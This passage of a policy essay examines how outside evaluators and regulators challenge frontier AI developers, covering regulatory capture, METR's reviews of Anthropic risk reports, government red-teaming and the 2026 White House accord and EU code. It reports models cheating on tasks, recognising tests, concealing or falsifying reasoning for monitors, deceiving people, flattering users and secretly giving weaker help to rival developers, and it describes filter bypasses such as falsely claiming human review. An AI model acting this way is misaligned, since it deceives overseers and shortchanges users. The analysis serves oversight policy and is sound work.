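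The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported on this process in October 2019. Boeing had first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It later extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal part of the tail about four times as far. Separate groups in the FAA received only fragments of information about MCAS, and Boeing did not update important certification documents to reflect the changes. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. It also heard of signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

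The *Final Committee Report* that Democratic staff of the US House transportation committee published in September 2020 shows that Boeing helped to create the FAA's ignorance. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the session, and none told the FAA.

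Boeing also had a strong motive to make MCAS sound unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed not describing MCAS as a new function, because doing so might lead to more certification work and training. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

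Other decisions are harder to blame on ignorance. The House staff found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example on protecting the rudder cables from engine debris. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and relied on an emergency instruction telling pilots how to respond.

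The FAA seems to have suffered from both ignorance and capture. It lacked the people and the information to understand MCAS, and Boeing deliberately withheld some of that information. The managers' decisions on the rudder cables look more like capture, since their specialists had already warned them of the danger, though managers can also honestly disagree with specialists. If this was capture, it was probably weak, because flying remained very safe by historical standards and no one seriously proposed abolishing the FAA.

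Congress also treated the problem as a mixture of capture and ignorance. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 authorised money for more FAA specialists and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It gave the FAA a say over which of the manufacturers' employees could act on its behalf, and set penalties for managers who interfere with those employees. It restricted the delegation of critical design features until the FAA has checked the assumptions behind them. But it kept the system of delegation, because the FAA could not have replaced Boeing's engineers.

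The FAA delegated work on one version of the MCAS software to Boeing and did not properly reconsider that delegation when Boeing made the software more powerful late in development. To avoid the same mistake, an AI overseer that lets a developer run some of the required tests should make the developer tell it when a model gets new tools or more freedom to act. The overseer can then take back any test that has become more important.

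### Officials who expect to change sides

The best evidence that future jobs influence officials comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners were also more lenient towards other prospective employers, and the effects were strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners. This makes it less likely that examiners were simply joining firms whose inventions they admired. The patents they granted were also broader and less cited by later inventors, which suggests that they had approved weaker applications.

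Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found a different pattern among US banking regulators, whose careers they traced from published CVs. More people moved in both directions between regulatory agencies and banks when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, one would expect fewer regulators to move to banks at those times. The researchers thought the pattern fitted a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which banks hire regulators because they understand the rules. Such regulators have a reason to make the rules complicated, but not necessarily lenient. This evidence is less direct than the patent study's, because job moves don't show how an individual regulator treated a particular bank.

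The effects of the revolving door probably depend on the agency. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reviews research that finds signs of capture at the patent office and possible cultural bias at the US securities regulator, but more favourable results elsewhere. Worryingly, an AI evaluator's staff, like patent examiners, make technical judgements that outsiders find hard to check, and the companies they judge might soon offer them jobs.

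An industry may lose influence when its experts move into government. *Going Into Government* (Hübert, Rezaee and Colner, 2021) models a government that must make concessions to a company to get its expertise. If an expert leaves the company for the government, the government can develop good policies itself and needs to concede less, even if the expert still agrees with the company. The expert may want to move, because a better-designed policy can be worth more to them than the concessions their old employer loses.

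In the model, the new recruit can't change what the government is trying to achieve. That assumption is reasonable for a specialist who builds tests to someone else's specification, but less so for a chief scientist at a small institute, who may help decide which dangers it looks for. It is therefore safest to employ developers' former staff in jobs where their knowledge matters a lot and somebody else sets the aims.

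### What cooling-off periods cost

A cooling-off period stops people from moving straight between an overseer and the companies it oversees, or limits what they may do after moving. The rule for some FAA inspectors and certification staff is fairly narrow. For two years, a company they oversaw may not use them to represent it before the FAA, but it can hire them for other work.

De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why ordinary anti-corruption rules don't prevent regulatory capture. A bribe requires an agreement that somebody might expose, but officials need no such agreement to learn from their predecessors' careers that friendly regulators get good jobs. De Chiara and Schwarz also warn that closing the revolving door creates inefficiencies.

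For AI, the main drawback of barring former staff from joining developers is that fewer experts would join the institute. Suppose ten people could lead white-box tests for an institute that needs four, and six of them would refuse a job that barred them from AI companies for two years after they left. The institute would have to hire all four of the others, even if some were bad at the rest of the job. It could pay people while they waited, which would cost £290,000 per person over two years at AISI's top advertised salary of £145,000. But many of them could earn several times as much at a developer, and their skills would become outdated during the wait.

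A ban on working for any developer therefore seems too restrictive at present. A ban on representing a developer before the institute where a person used to work would be less restrictive, because it lets people use their technical skills elsewhere. It would also be less effective, since a developer could still reward a lenient evaluator with a research job.

Many organisations make staff withdraw from a case once they start discussing a job with the company involved. This is sensible, but it comes too late to prevent the leniency Tabakovic and Wollmann found towards firms that had not yet hired anyone. An overseer could add a second reviewer who is unlikely to want a job in the industry, and recheck a random sample of work by staff who later leave for a developer. Staff who know that someone may reopen their files should be less influenced by the prospect of a job.

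### The argument that evaluators help the developers

In 2026 some campaigners against extinction risks from AI argued that outside evaluation does more good for developers than for the public. They made three main complaints:

- Evaluations prevent harm only if someone must act on the results. The campaigners knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed, and thought the money and talent should have gone into campaigning for binding rules.
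- Evaluators reverse the burden of proof. They let companies carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous, when companies should have to show that their work is safe.
- Evaluators aren't independent. They need the companies' permission, come from the same social circle, and advertise the companies as partners. One critic had heard from insiders that they could not criticise developers publicly without losing access.

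Defenders replied that some AI laws exist, and that legislators find it easier to require tests that somebody has already developed. They compared this with medicine, where US law has required drug makers to provide evidence of safety since 1938 and of effectiveness since 1962. But both requirements followed public disasters, and the second built on an agency that already existed. On staffing, defenders said that people who understand a technical industry have often worked in it, and that critics should judge evaluators by their work rather than their connections.

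The campaigners answered that personal ties are still evidence, because people who bend their judgement rarely announce it. That is true, but the evidence is weak in a small field where nearly everyone knows everyone else. If captured and honest evaluators are about equally likely to have friends at Anthropic, knowing that an evaluator has friends there is very little help in judging whether they are captured.

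The complaint about the burden of proof is the most persuasive, though evaluators are only partly to blame, because the law decides who must prove what. Suppose 10 of 100 new systems are dangerous, and a test catches six of those while passing every safe one. Of the 94 systems that pass, four, or about 4%, are still dangerous. With the same work from the evaluator, a government that allows release unless a test reveals danger would let all 94 through, while one that requires less than a 1% chance of danger would stop them all until it had better evidence.

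Evaluators can still make the wrong rule look acceptable. AISI says that its tests aren't meant to certify any system as safe, but a company can advertise that AISI tested its model, and many people will take that as approval. An evaluator could insist that the company print the tests' main limitations next to any such statement, and could report how large a danger its tests might have missed.

The other complaints are harder to establish. Nobody has shown that the money spent on evaluations would otherwise have paid for successful campaigns, and some donors who fund technical tests would never fund lobbying. The campaigners also haven't met Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. METR has admitted that it left out some unflattering claims, which is evidence that its need for access puts it under pressure. But METR's warning about rogue deployments and AISI's report on Mythos 5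 suggest that any capture is far from complete.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Capture, ignorance and honest agreement can all end in the same approval, but they predict different things about what happens around it:

| What to look at | If the overseer is ignorant | If it is captured | If it honestly agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gets better experts or data | It becomes stricter | It stays lenient, or managers overrule the experts | It stays lenient, and the experts concur |
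| Reviewers without ties read the same file | They see problems it didn't recognise | They see problems it recognised and played down | They reach much the same view |
| The company is hiring, or access is up for renewal | Its findings stay the same | Its findings become gentler | Its findings stay the same |
| Mistakes come to light later | They favour the company mainly where it was the only source | They mostly favour the company | They go both ways |

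None of these tests is perfect. Reviewers with no apparent ties to industry may be less competent, and experts recruited from developers may agree with them because they share the same assumptions. Officials' ignorance can also have causes unrelated to industry. Mark Calabria, a former US housing finance regulator, wrote in ProMarket that economic theories of regulation explain almost everything except how often policymakers don't know the right answer or reason badly about it.

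Small samples are another difficulty. The patent office decides so many applications that researchers can detect a small bias, whereas an AI institute may examine only a dozen important systems a year. Suppose an institute changes its conclusion on eight of them after hearing from the developer, and all eight changes favour the developer. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. But developers mostly complain about mistakes that hurt them, so even an honest institute would make more changes in their favour.

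The reasons for the changes would be more informative than the count. An overseer could keep every draft, the developer's comments, and a note of the evidence behind each change for an outside reviewer to read later. If the developer supplied a missing test result that explains a softer conclusion, the change was probably honest. If an official softened the conclusion after a call from the developer's lawyers and recorded no new evidence, the reviewer should be suspicious. A call alone doesn't prove capture, but someone could use the record to ask the official what was said.

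It would also help if overseers wrote down, before a review, which results would lead them to object. An institute might state that it will oppose release if a model attacks outsiders in more than 1% of realistic simulations. If the model then attacks in 5% and the institute doesn't object, ignorance is a poor explanation, because its staff had already decided that such a result warranted opposition. They may have a good reason to change their minds, such as a fault in the simulations, but they would have to give it, and people outside the institute could check it.

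## Influence over the builder's decisions

An overseer's objection protects people only if it changes what the developer does. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested judging influence by the record of models changed because of validation.

For an AI developer, the entries in such a record can range from a corrected sentence in a report to a new experiment, a stronger safeguard or a cancelled release. The changes that demand the most of the developer count for most. Readers also need to know whether the developer would have made each change anyway.

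### Authority, standing, publicity and outside consequences

A challenger with authority can stop or restrict a system even if the developer disagrees, but only if it knows what the developer is doing. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India. Microsoft and OpenAI shared a safety board that was supposed to review such releases, but The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had not gone to the board first.

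Standing means that the company's leaders and staff take the challenger seriously. Authority may not last without it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had the legal right to do. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

Publicity can give outsiders influence over a builder's decisions. In June 2026, readers of Anthropic's system card for its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, noticed that the models would deliberately give less effective help to people trying to develop rival language models, without telling them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes a "huge outcry", after which Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the restriction visible. Anthropic kept the restriction, though Willison would have preferred that it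 be removed. The critics had unusual advantages, since Anthropic had disclosed the policy and many of the people it affected were researchers with large audiences. An obscure flaw in a test of sabotage would probably attract far less attention.

Customers, insurers and courts can also make a developer pay for ignoring a problem. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in the death, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. Lawsuits give companies a reason to be careful in advance, but a court usually hears about a particular danger only after it has hurt someone.

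### METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published an unusually detailed record of trying to change a developer's mind. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of its own. Anthropic had considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model planting hidden weaknesses in code or poisoning its successors' training data. METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It agreed with Anthropic fully about five of the ways and mostly about the other three.

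METR was less impressed by the evidence. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR was unsure, because it expected the model to recognise many of the artificial scenarios and knew of some minor bad behaviour that the tests had missed. It had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. Its other main objection was that Anthropic had provided very little evidence of what the model could not do.

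Anthropic gave METR its report on 11 February and answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent back a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic produced a revised report six days later. METR then dropped eight of its 23 objections. One of these was that Anthropic's original argument had mostly considered bad goals that arise from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, when other stages of training could produce them too. Clearer writing could address most of the objections that Anthropic resolved in those six days. METR's worries about test recognition and the model's unknown limits remained, and resolving those requires experiments.

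In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) considered whether Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research and so cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the model could not even replace the company's entry-level researchers. The model had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

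METR criticised the survey in detail:

- The lowest probability that employees could choose, for whether the model could become such a replacement within three months, was "<50%". Sixteen people who chose it might have meant 1% or 49%.
- The question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers.
- Five employees at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to ask what they had meant. Four then chose the lowest option.
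- The fifth never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The small sample also matters, although METR treated it as a minor problem. Even if all 16 had been randomly selected staff and had sincerely said no, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed (at 95% confidence).

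METR also argued that Anthropic was wrong to focus on ruling out full automation, because research could speed up enormously without it. For example, AI systems could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people chose only the general direction.

The two reviews produced a countable record of changes:

| Review | Significant objections | Minor objections |
|---|---|---|
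| Sabotage, March | 8, then 6 after Anthropic's revisions | 15, then 9 |
| Automated research, May | 5, then 4 after the revisions METR expected | 4, then 3 |

In May METR expected Anthropic to explain the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements the survey asked employees to imagine. The first correction matters because it concerns the company's main evidence. But none of the changes affected the release of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic launched on 5 February, before METR's first review began.

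Reviewing the model after its launch helped Anthropic's case. METR (2026) wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion about automated research if it had only Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Public use also made METR more confident in the conclusion about sabotage. A reviewer who had to approve the model before launch would not have had the evidence from public use, and might well have held the model back until Anthropic supplied more.

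Anthropic let METR publish its verdict that the company's evidence was inadequate, although it could have vetoed both reviews under a non-disclosure agreement. It used its rights only to have METR reword one minor point in the first review, about how the model's training had changed. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove secrets but not block a whole review. Because METR didn't ask for a halt, the reviews can't show whether Anthropic would have agreed to one.

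### Findings that changed a safeguard

Government institutes have a better record of changing the systems themselves. In 2025 the British AISI and the American CAISI attacked early versions of the filters that Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping with dangerous weapons. They found that an attacker could get past the filters by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material. They also found a universal jailbreak, a way of disguising harmful text that worked for nearly any forbidden request. Anthropic patched the first weakness and redesigned the safeguards in response to the second.

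OpenAI had similar help that year. AISI sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

These fixes would count towards the bank supervisors' test. Neither institute had the power to demand them, so their influence came from finding something the developer wanted to know. Engineers can hardly dispute a working attack, and the repair may take a few days. It is much harder to persuade a company to act on a doubt, such as METR's concern that a model might be recognising its tests, when the only remedy is months of research.

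### Releases that went ahead anyway

Apollo Research made a more demanding recommendation in 2025. After testing an early version of Claude Opus 4, it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally, because the model deceived people so readily. Anthropic published this advice in the system card, said it had since largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. Apollo had not tested that later version, so Anthropic did not simply ignore its warning. But Apollo had no power to insist on testing the new version before people used it.

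In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite doubts among its own testers. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests and trials with users looked good, so managers went ahead. The updated model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI called the release the wrong decision and said it would in future block launches over such concerns even when the test results were good.

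A year earlier, The Washington Post had reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. If the launch date takes priority over testing, the bank supervisors' rule against using seriously deficient models can fail without anyone openly rejecting it, because testers can run out of time before they find the deficiency.

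### Challengers on the payroll

The testers who had doubts about GPT-4o worked with OpenAI's unreleased models and did not need permission to see them. Employees usually know more than any outsider and are the most likely to see a problem in time to prevent it, but their managers decide their pay and future at the company.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a remedy from ordinary corporate governance. In the three lines model, the people who build and run a product manage its risks first. Risk and safety specialists support and question them. Internal auditors then check whether both groups are doing their work properly, and report directly to the board instead of to senior managers.

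Schuett expects three benefits. Auditors could discover that a safety practice exists on paper but does not work. They could give the board a more accurate picture than managers might choose to provide. Employees could also bring concerns to the auditors without going through the manager they are worried about. Schuett presents this as an obvious first step that other industries have already taken, but doesn't claim it would be enough.

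Before April 2025, an auditor might have asked OpenAI what would happen if expert testers disliked a model that scored well. The answer would have revealed a weak rule while it was still easy to change. But auditors mostly examine procedures, and a company can follow a sensible procedure and still build a dangerous system because nobody knows how to test for the danger. Auditors also depend on the board, and OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that their formal powers gave them little control when the staff sided with the chief executive.

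Staff may not always side with management. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills about models that researchers found difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. They said the models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

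OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and mentioned delaying the training of a recent model to improve security. Costly decisions like that delay belong in a record of influence, although Anthropic's statement doesn't establish who persuaded whom.

Worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so it is hard to know how widespread the doubts are. An overseer could find out by anonymously surveying everyone who has worked with a model. Drawing on METR's criticisms, it should let people give any probability, word the questions neutrally, and not follow up only with those who gave alarming answers. A board would find it difficult to ignore a result such as "40% of the safety staff would not release this model".

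Some employees want the companies to keep their strongest models for internal use instead of releasing them. But as Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out, keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It also prevents outside researchers who have only a customer's access from examining it. METR was an exception because the companies let it examine their internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

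### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has shown that it can overrule a developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

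Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce often uses private "is-informed" letters like this one to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one so broadly. When the article appeared, the government had not published the letter, its reasons, or its legal basis.

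Most of what the public knows about the technical grounds for the directive comes from Anthropic, the company whose product was suspended. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had described a possible jailbreak only verbally. It essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic examined a report that it believed was the basis for the order and found that the model had identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

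Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns about the models with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the export control bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. No other agency had reviewed the order, and Kessler said the rules did not require it.

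CAISI's reported view of the safeguards makes the order harder to understand. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after this change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards in place when Commerce acted. They could still have believed that one gap needed closing, but the government would have to explain why that gap justified withdrawing the whole model.

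The order produced a change. Anthropic lost about two and a half weeks of sales, and its new filter now blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On influence alone, the order achieved more than METR has. But the bank supervisors asked for critical analysis by objective, informed people, and the public can't judge whether Commerce had any. Just Security reports that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some to suspect that the government was singling out the company. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which somewhat weakens that suspicion.

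Officials may have had good reasons that they couldn't publish without showing people how to attack the model. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings secret, but they normally give the bank a written account of what is wrong so that its staff can correct the problem or dispute the facts. Commerce could have given Anthropic a similar account, shown the evidence to cleared experts outside the department, and published a summary once the filter was working. On the public record, officials used their power effectively, but the episode can't count as effective challenge.

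### Whether a veto makes developers share less

Anthropic's statement supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, as long as it acts through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". Others worry that developers will hide problems from anyone who can stop a launch. Suppose a company finds a worrying result, and advice from an institute with a veto would be worth $2 million. If telling the institute creates a 5% chance of a $100 million delay, the expected loss is $5 million, so the company keeps quiet, though it would have told an institute without a veto.

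The events of June strengthen this worry. Anthropic said that before the launch it had worked with the US government, AISI and others to test Fable's safeguards with thousands of hours of attacks. That cooperation did not protect it from an abrupt order. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic for cooperating and asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily. But a threat encourages cooperation only if companies can expect better treatment for cooperating.

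The objection is weaker if a developer needs approval to release a model. Suppose the institute knows that a certain test should exist, and a missing result would create a 20% chance of the same $100 million delay. Withholding the result would cost the developer $20 million on average, while disclosing it would cost only $5 million, so the developer would disclose it. This incentive applies only to tests that the institute knows about or requires.

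Separating the people who hear about mistakes from those who punish them may help overseers learn of problems that nobody outside the builder has thought of. American aviation has done this since 1976. Pilots send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which shares the lessons without names, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an accidental violation reported within ten days. Pilots file many reports even though the FAA can still suspend licences. There are too few AI developers for this kind of anonymity, since a description of a serious incident would often identify the company, but a promise not to penalise reported faults could still work.

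An overseer also needs powers milder than a ban. An AI regulator could limit a model to certain customers, require closer monitoring, or ask for two more weeks of tests. A company has less reason to hide a problem that will probably delay its product by two weeks than one that could get the product banned. The regulator would also find it easier to act on moderate evidence, which is usually all it will have before a release.

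## How present laws, standards and agreements arrange outside challenge

A regulator can ask for two more weeks of tests only if a law or a contract lets it. In December 2026 the main arrangements for frontier AI are a voluntary accord with the White House, a European law with a code of practice, state laws in California and New York, a US framework for testing models before release, and a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves. It is useful to ask of each one who chooses the challenger, who pays, what access is a right, who sees the findings, and who must act on them. The answers suggest how well each arrangement provides for the three conditions of effective challenge:

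| Arrangement | Competence | Incentives | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Depends on whom each company hires | Weak | Weak outside the company |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Strong on paper | Fairly strong | Strong in law since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Requires no outside evaluator | Some protection for whistleblowers in California | Moderate |
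| US access before release | Strong, especially on cybersecurity | Mixed | Strong but unpredictable |
| AEF-1, the evaluators' standard | Helped by minimum access | Fairly strong | None of its own |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

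1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

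This resembles the three lines model that Schuett recommended for AI developers, with an outsider added. It is a sensible design for a company that wants to find its own faults, but the outsider's position is much less clear.

The accord calls for each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). None of the four layers defines "independent", so a company could hire a firm that already depends on it for other work. The layers also set no minimum level of access and don't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

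The auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor has to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could have found that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor was working as intended even though, by Anthropic's own account, it would probably not have flagged Mythos 5.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

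The accord came without dates. In December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
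| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will also hire them a month before the standards are due. That could be useful if an auditor gets to criticise a draft before the company adopts it. But a company could also write standards it knows it will pass, then have the auditor confirm that it passes.

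The White House's December wording may give the auditors a wider task. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Taken literally, this would let the auditor assess whether a control is good enough as well as whether it is switched on. Each company will define the scope of the task in its contract with the auditor, so the contracts matter more than the deadlines.

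The task force has some political weight. In October it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the companies' promises remain voluntary, and the administration has set no penalty for breaking them.

The accord's incentives are weak because the company chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under the old system in Gujarat. Influence runs mainly through the company's own board, which may turn out to have little power, as OpenAI's did in 2023. A company could improve on the accord on its own by giving its auditor a fixed term, the right to publish a summary, and the same access as an employee. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised outside evaluators that access in September.

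### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or a loss of control over a model. The duty to use outside evaluators comes from a code of practice published in July 2025, not from the Act itself. Companies may sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, but Meta declined to. Companies may also comply by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

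Unlike the White House accord, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines independence. Under its definition, an independent external evaluator has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and is free from the company's control in reaching conclusions. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect that freedom.

Read strictly, this definition would disqualify everyone, since no one can test an unreleased model without depending on the company for access. The drafters presumably meant dependence that could affect the conclusions. But the code sets no threshold for financial dependence. A contract is surely acceptable if it brings in 2% of an evaluator's income and unacceptable if it brings in 60%. METR accepts free use of models, which falls somewhere in between, and the definition doesn't specify where.

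The code is strongest on what evaluators need in order to be competent. The company must give them:

- adequate access to the model, which where appropriate includes its activations, its raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- relevant information, such as training data and the results of earlier tests;
- enough time, for which the code considers at least 20 business days appropriate in most cases;
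- enough computing power and engineering support to run long tests and repeat them.

The company also may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission. This addresses the concern that staff could read an evaluator's secret questions on the company's own computers.

Twenty business days is far better than the few days some testers described in July 2026. It is roughly the time needed for the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels, with better access to the model's internals. The phrase "as appropriate" is open to dispute, and a company will usually interpret it first.

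#### When a company may do without an outsider

A company may skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

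This exemption mostly helps companies that release a model weaker than an existing one, because a new frontier model should score higher on some test that matters. A company also probably can't stay exempt all the way to the frontier by improving its models in small steps and comparing each with the last, because a reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment.

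The other exemption applies when a company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. It must start the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it has identified. If the search fails, it may assess the model alone, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

It would be unreasonable to ban a model because every evaluator was busy. But with so few evaluators, companies may often fail to find one, and a company has some control over whether it does. It could offer terms that good evaluators refuse, such as a veto over their report, and then truthfully announce that nobody suitable had applied. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, should therefore ask to see the terms on offer and the reasons for every rejection. A company that releases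 models every few months also needs a standing arrangement with evaluators, because a call of 20 working days followed by an evaluation of the same length takes eight weeks.

The code doesn't set a definite consequence for the missing evaluation, since "take into account" could mean a month's delay or one sentence in a report. Under a firmer rule, a company without an outside evaluator could release a model only to a limited group of customers until somebody had tested it.

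#### The AI Office's powers

Under the code, the company chooses the outside evaluator, and the code doesn't say who must pay. The company sends the AI Office a report on each model, and this report should include any outside evaluator's report. The public gets a summary at most, with sensitive material removed.

An evaluator can't stop a release, but the Commission can. Its powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls took effect on 2 August 2026. Under the Act, it may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and may ask for access to the source code. A public body then chooses the challenger, and access is a legal right. This is closer to a bank examiner's position than anything else in force for frontier AI.

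The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, which is too large to treat as an ordinary business expense.

The AI Office also receives information that a company might prefer to keep private. Companies that signed the code must report serious incidents by deadlines that vary with the harm: two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The reports must eventually include a root cause analysis, which AISI lacked when it tried to explain Mythos 5's behaviour.

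The office's weak point is likely to be its expertise. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter called for its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute republished. With fewer experts, the office would have to rely on the companies' reports and on the same few evaluators as everyone else, and it often wouldn't know when to use its strong powers.

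### California and New York

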